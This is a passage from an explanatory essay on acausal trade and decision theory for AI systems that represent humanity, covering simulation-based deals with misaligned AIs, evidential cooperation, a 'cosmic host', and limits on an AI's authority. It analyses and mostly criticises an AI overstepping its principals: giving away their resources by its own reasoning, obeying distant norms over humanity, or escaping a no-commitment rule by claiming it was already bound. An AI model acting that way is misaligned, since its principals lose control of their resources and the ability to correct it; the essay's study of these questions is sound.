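No single policy can represent all these people. Matolcsi suggests that those who want the deal give up part of their own share of the future for it, without asking the total utilitarians to contribute. He says he intends to do this himself. Nobody could then complain that the AI had used their resources for a deal they rejected. But the AI would have to let people opt out, which it could not do if it had already committed all of humanity's resources.

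### Which prior

With square-root values, exchanging 4% for 4% is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is below about 91%. At 95% the exchange lowers humanity's expected value, mostly because humanity gives up more than it needs to. Judged from the prior, the misaligned AI has a 95% chance of receiving a share and only a 5% chance of having to give one up. If it values paperclips in proportion to their number, it should be willing to leave people 4% in exchange for as little as 0.21%. On those terms, the deal raises humanity's expected value from 0.950 to 0.959.

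The prior also determines how much insurance to buy. If the terms are exactly fair according to the prior, an agent with square-root values does best by ending up with the same share in both histories, equal to its prior probability of success. After a success, an AI with a prior of 95% would therefore give away 5% of what humanity has. At 50% it would give away half, and at 20% it would give away four fifths. Suppose the principals thought all along that success was 95% likely, while their AI judges policies from a prior of 50%. After the success they expected, the AI would give half of the reachable universe to a paperclip maximizer that never came into being.

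It is also unclear what the prior measures. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares points out that someone who thinks we have a 20% chance of success need not think that 20% of the histories starting from here succeed. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches that all exist. If alignment is too hard for us, we fail in nearly all of them, and the 20% reflected only our ignorance. Soares calculates that if success depended on 75 separate even-odds quantum coincidences, the surviving branches would have so little weight that everything they owned would hardly buy the others a single star. Conversely, if alignment turns out to be easy, there are hardly any failed branches to insure.

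The 50% could be a real frequency among histories, or it could be like the odds on a digit of pi that no one has computed. An AI that is updateless about both kinds of uncertainty will make the concession in both cases. Its principals might accept the first concession and be appalled by the second, which helps no one in any history. Matolcsi replies to Soares that we needn't count branches of history from today. Human history could still have gone many ways two centuries ago, so more of the branches from that point may succeed. That may be right, but then the size of the concession depends on the date from which the AI counts, which the theory doesn't specify.

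### Paying through simulations

Matolcsi's version avoids the assumption, which may seem odd, that a victorious misaligned AI would care about paperclips in another history. He proposes that humanity, after succeeding, run many simulations of societies about to build very capable AI. The simulations have to be good enough that an AI that has just taken over inside one can't tell it from reality. If this AI leaves people alive and free on Earth, and changes its own code so that it will keep doing so, humanity gives it ten real planets. It has to make the change before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that harms people can expect at most a server to run on.

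Now consider an AI that really has taken over. Sparing Earth costs it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is a simulation. If it thinks the probability of a simulation is r, sparing Earth is worth

10r − (1 − r) = 11r − 1

planets, which is positive when r is above about 9%. Even an AI that follows CDT could accept this, since it thinks that it may be about to cause somebody to give it ten planets. On the human side, the payment is still purely acausal. After a success, the simulations rescue nobody in the history that pays for them.

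Soares objects that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs to give resources to, since one failed history might end in paperclips and another in giant gold obelisks. The deal can accommodate many kinds of AI, at least if they are updateless too. If there are 100 equally likely kinds, each receives a hundredth of the resources, but has to spare people only in the one failure out of a hundred where it took over. Wrong guesses do make the deal worse for humanity. If nine tenths of the resources go to kinds of AI that would never have arisen, humanity has to give up ten times as much for the same protection.

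Matolcsi thinks this worry comes from the language of trade. In his scheme, an AI need only be unable to tell whether it is in a simulation, and the simulated AIs needn't resemble it. One critic answered that inventing plausible worlds is much easier than identifying the ones that really occur, and that a capable AI would notice if its own world were merely plausible. Neither side can test its claim without a superintelligence and a simulation made by a much later civilisation.

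### Cooperation through similarity

The deals so far require each side to expect something specific of the other. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a looser kind of cooperation, now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents that reason about choices much as we do but want different things. When we take their values into account, we gain evidence that they take ours into account, just as giving in Hofstadter's letter game is evidence that the other 19 people give. No agent has to simulate another or check whether a particular partner has kept its side.

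A larger universe increases both the expected gains and the expected losses from an AI's generosity, so size alone doesn't make the argument overwhelming. If the AI's generosity raises the chance that each distant agent is generous by only 0.1 percentage points, a million such agents would be expected to do 1,000 extra favours between them. But some of those agents share humanity's values, and the AI's generosity is evidence that they are giving things away too, which is a loss for humanity.

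Suppose that two sets of values, ours and theirs, are equally common. Each agent can do a favour that costs its own values c and benefits the other values by b. If the AI does the favour, this raises the chance that an agent with our values does likewise by d₁, and the chance that an agent with their values does so by d₂. Generosity then pays, by our values, when

d₂ × b > d₁ × c.

The number of agents cancels out, so the case for a concession depends on how much the AI's choice reveals about agents with different values, relative to how much it reveals about agents that share its values.

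Lukas Finnveden (2023) tries to estimate this ratio in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He notes that the argument for cooperating is nearly the same whatever one values, so one's choice should be about equally good evidence about people who share one's values and people who don't. On the other hand, we may learn most about agents who closely resemble us, and sharing our values may be an important part of the resemblance. He guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people with his own, so he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. At 10%, an AI should give up 1 unit of value for humanity to give the others 20, but not to give them 5.

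DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, expects the ratio to be much lower. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions correlate far more with those of agents who share their values, and he doubts that the argument should guide humans or early AIs, or probably even advanced superintelligences. If the ratio were 1%, an AI should do a favour only when the recipient gains at least 100 times what the AI gives up. There is no experiment to decide between 10% and 1%, and an AI could honestly arrive at either.

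Agents who agree to cooperate still need to settle on a compromise. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem and argues that the Nash solution could be a natural compromise for them to choose. In several toy examples, he also finds that the gains from trade fall as an agent becomes less confident that the other exists.

### Whose values count

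Finnveden restricts the argument to universe-wide values. People with these values care about what happens in places they can never reach, and would prioritize those places over their own surroundings if they could influence them enough. A utilitarian who minds suffering wherever it occurs has such values. Someone who wants her children to be safe and her town to flourish mostly does not, so distant agents have little to offer her. If an AI represents many people like her and gives away a galaxy to influence events beyond the horizon, it has misread its principals' values.

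It is harder to say which distant values to serve. Finnveden would be surprised if the argument gave the values of random aliens more than half the weight of our own. He considers the case for serving the values of distant misaligned AIs even more speculative, because their minds and circumstances probably differ more from ours. He also thinks cooperators should favour values that are common across the universe. In one of his examples, ten times as many agents share your idea of suffering as share your idea of a good future, but each correlates with you half as strongly. Work to reduce suffering then becomes five times as valuable to you as it was.

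An AI that followed this advice would put less into things only humans appreciate and more into what nearly all agents elsewhere want. Some people would welcome this. Others would have built the AI specifically so that music and football would survive in space, and would not want it to cut back on them to satisfy the average preferences of agents it cannot observe.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

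The probability that the strangers exist depends partly on *anthropics*, the study of what we can infer from the fact that we exist and from where we find ourselves. Bostrom describes one contested principle, the self-indication assumption, under which you treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. Suppose the astronomical evidence is evenly balanced between a universe with one civilisation and a universe with a thousand of the same size. Under the assumption, the second is 99.9% likely. If you reject it, you may well stay at 50%. With the same observations, an AI could therefore be nearly certain that it had partners or quite unsure, depending on whether it accepted the assumption.

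The same dispute affects the simulations. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of success and would then run 1,000 simulations. An AI that has just taken over, and that rejects the self-indication assumption, thinks it has a 5% chance of being in a simulation. That is below the 9% threshold, so it doesn't spare Earth. An AI that accepts the assumption compares an expected 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 simulated AIs with 0.95 real ones and puts the chance at 98%, so it spares Earth.

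An updateless AI judges policies by how many planets it expects them to yield under its prior, so it doesn't need to know whether it is in a simulation. With 1,000 simulations, the policy of sparing people gains 10,000 planets with a probability of 5% and otherwise loses one, so the AI adopts it. With a single simulation, the policy is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 = −0.45 planets, so the AI refuses. Humanity must promise more than 19 planets in total for this AI to spare one, whichever view of anthropics is correct. The question remains open for evidential cooperators, who do take their own situation into account.

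Humanity's own values are also evidence about what other civilisations want. If we are fairly typical, many of them may want roughly what we want. The universe would then be friendlier to our values, but there would be fewer agents with different values to compromise with, and so less reason for an AI to give up what is distinctively human.

### Norms shared with distant agents

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks discussions of acausal trade focus too much on pairs of agents. In his view, a civilisation should ask what nearly all reflective civilisations could agree on, and do that, rather than bargain with one paperclip maker. He calls this acausal normalcy, and says moral philosophy has long been attempting something like it.

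If A simulates B, which is simulating A, the process never ends, so Critch replaces simulations with arguments based on a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Roughly, if everyone will follow a norm once they have proved that it would hold if it provably held, then the norm does provably hold. The proof takes only a few lines. But the lemma doesn't show that distant civilisations are disposed to behave like this, which we would need to know.

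His candidate norms are mostly familiar ones about respecting boundaries. For example, alien civilisations should get our consent before visiting Earth and should not fill our surroundings with copies of themselves. He urges people to take time to consider whether they want such norms to influence them, so that they have a chance to refuse. He also doubts that AIs would follow the norms automatically.

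Bostrom gives humans less room to refuse. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. They might be old civilisations, superintelligences, whoever runs our simulation if we are in one, or a god. They may have norms, and we may have moral and prudential reasons to build an AI that respects those norms. He compares us to a guest who follows the house rules, and to a passenger who leaves the window of a shared sleeping compartment open because everyone else asked.

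His draft is tentative, but its claims are far-reaching. How hard a civilisation may push for its own goals would depend on the cosmic order, not on its own idea of fairness. Votes might be allotted per person, per civilisation, or even per unit of energy, and he thinks we shouldn't insist on the scheme we like best. An AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred this.

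Suppose humanity's AI works out what the cosmic norms are, and humanity rejects them. If the AI obeys the cosmic host anyway, it no longer represents humanity in any useful sense, because it takes its instructions from somebody else. It may still be doing the right thing, as a lawyer is when she refuses to help a client commit fraud, or as an AI would be if it refused to help humans enslave another species. But a lawyer who disapproves of a client usually resigns. She doesn't give the client's house to the people she thinks deserve it. An AI that controls humanity's resources can likewise refuse to do wrong on humanity's behalf without giving those resources away.

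The AI could also be mistaken about the norms. Bostrom acknowledges that, without direct communication, our own moral thinking might seem to be our only way of knowing what the host thinks. The AI would be in the same position, except that it reasons better. It would be telling its principals that beings they had never met, and that had sent no message, required them to give something up, with only its own reasoning as evidence. Bostrom also makes a more cautious suggestion, that a civilisation could keep its resources available until it can hear from the host or is closer to being the host's equal, though he adds that the host might care about what we decide now.

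Critch's view comes closer to protecting the principals. If the norms require consent before anyone crosses a boundary, an AI that gave away people's resources without asking would violate those norms. This assumes he has guessed the norms correctly, and he claims only that such norms are probably common.

### Trades that nobody can check

Under causal decision theory, all of these concessions are wasted. People who accept another theory still have to ask whether the counterpart exists and whether it reciprocates. In the deal between the AI humanity has if alignment succeeds and the misaligned AI that exists if it fails, suppose the misaligned AI leaves people their 4% with probability q if humanity's AI is disposed to make its own concession, and never otherwise. Humanity then loses 0.02 after a success and gains 0.2q on average after a failure. If the chance of success is 50%, the deal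 is worth making only if q is above about 10%.

Smaller deals need less confidence. For an exchange of one millionth of the resources, the threshold is 0.05%. If an AI values resources by their square root, even a tiny share after a failure matters so much that it would trade for one with a very doubtful partner. An AI that can imagine thousands of such partners could end up making concessions to many of them, and its principals would have no way of finding out which ones were real.

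Experience corrects such mistakes in ordinary trade, where a merchant whose partner never delivers stops sending goods. But an AI that overestimates q, or that trades with agents that do not exist, will never receive any sign of its error, because even a sound acausal trade returns nothing observable. Its principals could not tell from the results whether it had traded well or been fooled. They could examine its reasoning, but they would have little except their own guesses to check many of the important numbers against.

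Checking what the other agent did might even spoil the arrangement. A commenter under *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* notes that in classic acausal trade you usually want to verify whether the other agent is cooperating, while in evidential cooperation you don't. According to Finnveden, this is because an agent that follows EDT can influence only things it hasn't yet learned about. Once the AI knows what a distant civilisation did, its own choice is no longer evidence about that, so it has nothing to gain by making concessions. An AI that believed in evidential cooperation could therefore have a reason to act before finding out, much like the agents in a commitment race, although the commenter thinks such a race makes little sense for evidential cooperation alone. Principals who told it to investigate first would be asking it to give up its influence. Like the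 Center on Long-Term Risk, Finnveden suggests that it might be better to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects, at least until they and we are more competent.

Principals may also benefit from publishing a promise before anyone knows whether alignment will succeed. A misaligned AI could later read the promise, so publishing it may have an ordinary causal effect. Matolcsi says his main reason for writing was to give such an AI this evidence. Even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) could endorse such a promise in advance. An AI that worked out a similar deal for itself after alignment succeeded would not have that endorsement.

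### What our AI owes to strangers

Soares argues that decision theory gives other agents no general reason to be generous to us. On his account, an agent that follows FDT has no fondness for others that reason as it does, and it cooperates only when it gains by doing so. If its opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, it defects, since the rock will cooperate regardless. He thinks humans who build a misaligned AI without understanding it are like the rock. They release the AI whether or not it would reciprocate, so it has no reason to.

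The same reasoning limits what humanity's AI owes. If a distant civilisation's conduct doesn't depend on what the AI does, the AI gains nothing by making concessions to it, however similar their decision theories. It also owes nothing to agents that can't model it and don't resemble it. This rules out most imaginable claimants, so the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks an updateless AI must be kind to every mind in the universe.

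Soares's argument doesn't rule out all such concessions. He accepts that an agent should cooperate even with the rock if it expects mostly to meet opponents who cooperate only with agents that would have cooperated with the rock. He thinks the real universe is not like that, but an AI with different beliefs about which agents exist could accept his whole argument and still concede a great deal. He also allows for deals in which the other side's choice actually responds to ours. According to Matolcsi, he grudgingly agreed in discussion that the deal with successful branches might work.

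Decision theory covers only how an agent should act to get what it wants, so a wish to be generous has to come from the principals' values. People may decide that having happy aliens in the universe is worth giving up a few galaxies, whether or not the aliens would have done the same. An AI that knew this could make the gift without any theory of acausal trade, and people could vote on the amount.

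## Who should choose the representative's decision theory

Two AIs could want exactly what people want and agree about everything anyone has observed, yet treat distant agents differently because they use different decision theories. One might give those agents galaxies while the other gives them nothing. If nobody deliberately chooses the decision theory of the AI that represents humanity, training will determine it by accident.

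There are four main views about how to choose:

1. The AI should use its principals' own decision theory. It takes chances with what belongs to them, so it should take the chances they would take. Few people defend this outright, but many would say it is what acting on somebody's behalf means.
2. The AI should use the correct theory, whatever its principals believe, as an accountant should add correctly for a client who can't. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, holds that functional decision theory (FDT) is correct and its rivals are wrong. He wants Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to endorse it openly in the document that describes how Claude should behave.
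3. The AI should use the theory its principals would endorse after careful reflection. The Center on Long-Term Risk applies a similar test when it asks whether people would have endorsed a conflict on reflection.
4. The AI's decision theory should matter little, because nobody should give it the authority to make large commitments alone. The rules that AI developers publish for their models come closest to this view.

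### The correct theory and the right thing to build

Which decision theory is correct and which procedure to build into an AI are separate questions. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, separates them by which thought experiments are relevant to each. An AI designer can ignore a strange case because no AI will ever face it, but an ideal theory of rationality has to get that case right too.

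People who disagree about the ideal decision theory may still want similar AIs. A philosopher who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would build an AI that takes one box in Newcomb's problem, for the same reason a CDT agent would bind itself in advance to do so. Barnett thinks CDT has the right account of how choices affect outcomes, but still proposes an agent that chooses policies and refuses to update on observations during its lifetime. Barnett sees this refusal as a virtue when the agent needs others to believe its assurances.

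The theories disagree about predictions made before the AI existed, because only a follower of FDT might have reason to build an AI that honours them. Most agents beyond the horizon would have to rely on predictions that nothing we build can affect, so the choice of theory matters most for the concessions that people are least able to check.

### Using the principals' own theory

The principals don't agree on a theory. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 39% favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% favored taking one. Surveys of LessWrong's readers have found that large majorities favor taking one. An AI that copied its principals' opinion would behave differently for philosophers than for LessWrong readers. Most people have never heard of the problem.

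Behavior is a poor guide for an AI trying to infer people's decision theories. The same woman may vote because she thinks that if she stays home, people like her will too, which is evidential reasoning. She may also skip the gym because one visit won't make any difference, which is causal reasoning. If she keeps a promise to her dead father, neither theory explains it unless she cares about promises for their own sake.

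Priors raise the same problem. A commenter on Wei Dai's 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (UDT is updateless decision theory) suggests that an aligned AI should learn its user's prior, but adds that this can't be enough because the AI needs a prior of its own before it can learn anyone else's. Its designers have to supply that initial prior, so some of the AI's outlook can't come from the people it represents.

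Even a principal with a clear decision theory may not want a representative who shares it. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which Stormy can blackmail Donald over an indiscretion. Refusing to pay and exposing her would hurt them both, so he would rather pay, and she knows it. Suppose he would lose 10 by paying and 50 by exposing her. If he handles the matter himself, he loses 10. If he hires a lawyer who is known to expose every blackmailer, however much it hurts the client, Stormy has no reason to blackmail him and he loses nothing.

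Donald still believes his own theory of what is rational, and he has used it to choose someone who doesn't follow it. An AI that simply imitated him would pay the 10, and he could fairly complain about being given it. So on the better version of this view, the AI should use whatever decision procedure its principals' theory would select for a delegate. Donald also has to accept the lawyer's terms, because if Stormy turns out to be reckless, the lawyer will expose her and Donald will lose 50.

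### Why a CDT agent does not become an FDT agent

The choice of decision theory matters even if a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice a bad one and replace it. A CDT agent would rewrite itself, but it would not become an FDT agent.

Suppose that on Sunday a rival copies the code of an AI that follows CDT. On Tuesday the AI realizes that others will predict it, so it rewrites itself. On Wednesday a second rival copies the new code. Each rival will run its copy to predict the AI's move in a prisoner's dilemma, and will then make the same move. As in the twin case, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect.

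When the AI rewrites itself, it chooses its new code by what that code will cause. The Wednesday rival will see the new code, so the AI makes itself cooperate with that rival and earns $1,000,000. The AI can't change what the Sunday rival has already copied, so it makes itself defect against that rival. But when the Sunday rival runs its copy, the copy rewrites itself in the same way. The rival foresees the defection and defects too, so the AI gets $1,000. An FDT agent would have earned $1,000,000 from each rival.

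The rewritten AI knows all this and still has no reason to change, because another rewrite would come later and could cause even less. People who work on the problem call the result *son-of-CDT*. An FDT agent that examined itself by its own theory would also see no reason to change. Greater intelligence corrects a wrong belief about physics because the belief leads to predictions that fail, but neither of these agents is making a prediction that fails, and they disagree about what counts as a loss.

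Distant agents that have already modelled humanity's AI, or that no signal from us can reach, are like the Sunday rival. An AI that started with CDT would give them nothing, however wise it became, while one that started with FDT might give them a lot. The starting theory could therefore determine how humanity's AI treats most of the universe.

CDT agents might still make some of these concessions if they suspect that they are inside a prediction. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study agents that think they may be a simulation that the predictor is running. In Newcomb's problem, if you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If you are the real person, it loses you $1,000. With a 50% chance of each, one box is better by

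0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A chance of just over one in a thousand is enough. The argument assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. That might not be true of a selfish person, but it should be true of a representative, whose principals are the same people in either case.

The argument may extend to Omega's request for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega has to find out what you would do on tails, perhaps by simulating you being told that it landed tails. If so, when you are told it landed tails, you can't be sure whether you are the simulation. If you think the two possibilities are equally likely, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss, and a CDT agent pays. People who chose a CDT representative because they didn't want it to pay Omega could find that it pays anyway.

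Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policies CDT allows in this way include the one that was best beforehand. One condition is that the other agent's behavior varies continuously with one's own. Where it jumps abruptly, there are cases in which no reasonable view about where one might be makes CDT agree with the best policy.

### Finding the correct theory

There is a good argument that the AI should simply use the correct decision theory. If FDT is correct and the AI follows CDT out of respect for its principals, it will miss deals worth millions to them, and they may never learn why. Professionals also regularly act on knowledge their clients lack. But it is hard to establish which theory is correct without assuming the answer.

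Choosing a decision theory for an AI is itself a decision. Someone who uses CDT to make it asks what each design will cause from now on and chooses something like son-of-CDT, while someone who uses FDT chooses FDT. Each is satisfied with the result, and neither has given the other a reason to change.

Comparing how well each theory's followers do does not settle which theory is better. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box leave richer on average. Defenders of CDT would instead compare people who faced boxes with the same contents, and among these, the ones who took both are always $1,000 richer. Choosing between these comparisons requires deciding whether the contents of the boxes count as fixed, which is what the theories disagree about. Average outcomes are also an unreliable test in other cases. In the smoking lesion case, people who don't smoke live longer on average, but Yudkowsky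 and Soares agree with CDT that you should smoke.

A tournament wouldn't settle the matter either, because the winner depends on who enters. Dai describes a population made up mostly of updateless agents with a few CDT agents among them. Nobody can tell who is who, and the agents meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma once. With the twin payoffs and a population that is 90% updateless, the updateless agents cooperate, because they mostly meet one another, and earn 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average. The CDT agents defect and earn

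0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000.

A CDT agent in this population doesn't want to become updateless, and Dai thinks it seems to have a good reason. He asks how we can then call updateless theories a clear advance. One commenter didn't consider this a serious problem, since being able to cheat when everyone else thinks they can't is always an advantage. But that doesn't explain why a rational agent should give up the advantage.

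Another commenter argued that no theory could do best against everyone. In Chicken, any sensible agent swerves if the other driver is a rock, which can't swerve. With the payoffs used for commitment races, the rock gets 4 and the sensible agent gets 1, while two sensible agents who both swerve get 3 each. So the rock does better than followers of the ideal theory do against each other. Dai replied that a rock has no decision theory, so it doesn't raise the same puzzle as the CDT agents, who had reasons for choosing to defect.

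One could also require that a theory endorse itself. CDT fails this test, since a CDT agent wants to rewrite itself. This is evidence against building CDT agents, but passing the test proves little. An agent that wants only paperclips endorses its own goal, and son-of-CDT, the theory a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow, also endorses itself.

A decision theory can also conflict with the principals' values, even if it is supposed to concern only how they pursue them. Dai points out that UDT implicitly assumes that agents have no *indexical* values, meaning values that refer to oneself or one's own place in the world. Suppose a machine copies you overnight, and in the morning each of you can keep $10 or give the other $15. If you value the two of you equally, you should give, and you each end up with $15. Many people might keep the $10 because they care more about themselves than about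 a copy. Similarly, people who refuse to destroy our Hubble volume for the sake of ten others in a history that didn't happen may care more about the place where they and their children live. UDT doesn't allow for that preference, so an AI that followed UDT could treat it as an error.

Dai's list of open problems also includes how to define what would have happened if an algorithm had returned a different output, and how people can reason about their similarity to other agents when they can't read their own source code. Fourteen years after he published the general theory of updateless choice, he wasn't sure that UDT was on the right track, and he had mostly turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical questions get answered.

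Mowshowitz acknowledges that FDT has open problems but still wants Anthropic to endorse it explicitly. He argues that this would be no more controversial than the virtue ethics the company already relies on. But an AI instructed to follow an unfinished theory would have to fill the gaps by its own judgment, perhaps in ways the instruction's writers did not foresee. An AI told to "use the correct theory" would in practice use whichever theory it or its developers believed to be correct.

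### What people would endorse on reflection

If nobody knows the right decision theory yet, the AI could try to work out what its principals would conclude if they had more time, information and patience. This would respect their outlook without holding them to their mistakes. It would also let the AI begin with ordinary tasks and put off deciding the hard questions until it had thought about them.

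Reflection works well for questions whose answers somebody can check. Some writers on AI safety use the term *wisdom concepts* for views that help define what counts as a catastrophic mistake but that no clear test can show to be right or wrong. Decision theories, the choice of a prior and the principles of anthropics all belong in this category.

Suppose that an aligned AI, excellent at everything people can test, is deciding whether to trade with distant superintelligences. It estimates a 21% chance that one of them makes decisions as it does, and it justifies this number by saying that its methods have given accurate forecasts in thousands of trials. But those trials covered only questions whose answers could eventually be checked, and trusting its methods elsewhere is a further philosophical choice. The AI can consult its developers' records and ask what they would have thought under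 ideal conditions, but then it has to decide which conditions are ideal.

The AI has to begin this reflection with some attitudes. Suppose it revises any theory whose consequences strike it as absurd. If paying Omega for nothing strikes it as absurd, it will move away from updateless theories. If abandoning a plan after the coin toss seems absurd to it when it would have agreed to that plan beforehand, it will move towards them. Either path may look like progress and end in a stable, sophisticated position. Developers can't infer from the AI's loyalty and competence that people would endorse its starting attitudes, because its record of loyal and competent work doesn't test them.

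Handing the question back to people doesn't remove the problem, because human reflection also depends on who does it and in what circumstances. A government might choose the philosophers who do the reflecting, and philosophers working during a race between AI companies might settle on the view most convenient for the race.

The AI could instead admit its uncertainty and spread its confidence across several theories, but this isn't necessarily cautious. Suppose the AI is 95% confident in CDT and 5% confident in evidential decision theory (EDT). It is considering a concession that would lose humanity 1 unit of value. Under CDT, the concession achieves nothing. Under EDT, it is evidence of generosity by so many distant agents that it is worth 1,000. If the AI adds the two up, the concession is worth

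0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 1 = 49.05,

so it concedes. Philosophers know this argument as the evidentialist's wager. The theory that claims the largest stakes gets its way, even if the AI and its principals think it is almost certainly wrong. The AI could give each theory votes in proportion to its probability instead, and then it would refuse. Whether to add or to vote is another question that no observation can answer.

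Reflection could still help. An AI could reflect from many starting points and compare the results. If the results nearly all agreed about a commitment, the AI's starting attitudes would matter much less. If they didn't, the AI would learn that the answer depended on attitudes somebody had to choose, and it could tell its principals which ones. The principals would then be choosing deliberately, though with no more proof than the AI had.

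### Whose attitude to risk

The answer people reach on reflection may also depend on their role. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls a version of this the *moral proxy problem*. An artificial agent may act for an individual user (a "low-level agent") or for a "high-level agent", such as a designer or regulator, who controls the choices of many machines. Thoma argues that these two should sometimes want the machine to act differently, even if they have the same values.

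In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue center can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three, which is 1.5 on average. Thoma thinks a human coordinator who faced this choice once could reasonably prefer to save one person for certain. But suppose a designer is setting the policy for a hundred independent emergencies of this kind. The cautious policy saves 100 people. The riskier one saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below one in 2,000. Thoma concludes that a machine acting for the designer should be *risk neutral*, meaning that it should consider only the average.

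Using the principals' own decision theory raises the same ambiguity. A person who has just seen Omega's coin land tails is, like the coordinator, deciding a single case. The designer of an AI is choosing a policy for every situation the AI might meet, and from that position paying looks better. Anyone who asks what humanity would endorse has to say which of these positions humanity is in.

The designer's argument for risk neutrality doesn't carry over to an updateless AI, though. In the rescue case, all hundred emergencies happen, and the extra 50 people are alive at the end. Such an AI similarly adds up outcomes across possible worlds, but perhaps only one of those worlds exists. If the AI gives up a large part of humanity's resources on a bet that looked good from its prior, there may be no other worlds where gains make up for the loss.

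Attitudes to risk are also easier to discover and respect than decision theories. People reveal them whenever they buy insurance, and according to Thoma we tend to accept a range of them as reasonable. Defenders of CDT and FDT usually think the other side is mistaken, and few everyday choices show which theory someone follows. Thoma mentions the attractive principle that, when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should adopt the most cautious one that is still reasonable. Decision theories can't be ranked by caution in this way, because CDT is cautious about concessions to strangers but in the twin case leaves you with $1,000 when you could have had a million.

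Companies and governments shouldn't impose one answer to questions on which reasonable people disagree, so one option is to let individuals choose their own machines' settings. But separate choices can leave everyone worse off. Thoma cites self-driving cars, where everyone might choose a selfish setting although they would all prefer that everyone chose an altruistic one. The same could happen when principals choose their representatives' decision theories. In Dai's population, a principal whose agent is anonymous earns $1,000 more by sending a CDT agent, whatever the others send. If every principal does this, each earns $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

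Individual settings are also suitable only for decisions that people can make separately. They could work for each person's own share of a deal, but not for a threat that would start a war for everybody.

### Limiting what the AI may decide

The remaining view is that people can leave these questions open if the AI lacks the authority to act on its own answers. The AI doesn't need the right theory to make ordinary bargains, since followers of all the main theories would accept the good ones. The table shows which of several acts an agent would choose under each theory, ignoring any doubt about whether it is in a simulation.

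| What the AI could do | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a public treaty on good terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sign up to pay Omega, before Omega predicts anything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate with a twin it cannot contact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay Omega after the coin lands tails, without having signed up | No | No | Yes |

An AI's principals could let it do whatever all three theories recommend and require it to ask them about everything else. They would still have to judge the terms of a treaty, but they wouldn't need to settle a dispute in decision theory first.

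Developers already publish rules that fit this approach, although they wrote them for assistants and software agents, not for ambassadors to other civilisations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says the assistant should work out which of its actions could turn out wrong if it has misread what the user wants, and check with the user when that seems necessary. It should also control side effects and stay within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions are incomplete, the company expects a model to fill in the details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. It would be a small step to ask a representative to work out which of its actions could turn out wrong if it has misjudged its principals' decision theory.

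Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favors good judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. Anthropic thinks rules make the most sense when errors could be severe, when the model's judgment may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate it. All three conditions would apply to an AI that bargained for humanity.

Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, for example when a person with the proper authority tells it to stop an action. During the current period of AI development, it wants Claude to put this above its broader ethical principles, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. Anthropic explains that training is imperfect and may leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views that people need to be able to correct. A bad decision theory could be one of these mistaken views, and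 the AI would have great trouble noticing it on its own.

Anthropic in effect asks Claude to commit to accepting oversight even when Claude thinks resisting would be better. An updateless AI could keep this commitment as firmly as it would keep a promise to pay Omega. Updateless reasoning is therefore compatible with human control if accepting correction is among the policies the AI considers best from its prior.

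Like the principals' veto, limits on the AI's authority can make its threats and promises less believable. The AI may also miss some opportunities while the principals deliberate, particularly if it follows EDT, since an EDT agent loses its evidential influence over anything it has already learned about. An updateless AI loses less by waiting. If Omega has predicted that the AI will pay, it usually doesn't matter whether it pays today or in a year, so an AI that feels bound by an old acausal bargain can often ask its principals first.

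A badly worded limit could also fail completely. Suppose the AI may not make commitments without approval. An updateless AI that decides it has been bound by a commitment all along can give away a tenth of humanity's stars without breaking this rule, because by its own account it is not making a new commitment. The limit should therefore apply to actions, such as transferring resources, destroying territory or building a successor without the same limit. The AI would then need approval for the transfer, no matter when it thinks it became bound.

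Requiring a vote before the AI can make concessions is not neutral between decision theories. A follower of FDT would say that an AI under this limit has already turned down many deals, and that the distant agents who modelled it know this. But people can give the AI more authority later, when they understand these questions better, whereas they can't recover a galaxy it has already given away.

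## Which decision theories current AI models favour

Limits like these matter most if the AI's own reasoning would lead it to make commitments its principals would refuse. Researchers have begun to measure how current AI models reason about decision theory, mostly by giving them multiple-choice questions and very small games. The results are relevant to the second premise of the central argument, that the representative reasons updatelessly or acausally, but they provide little evidence about the other four premises.

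### Questions about Newcomb-like problems

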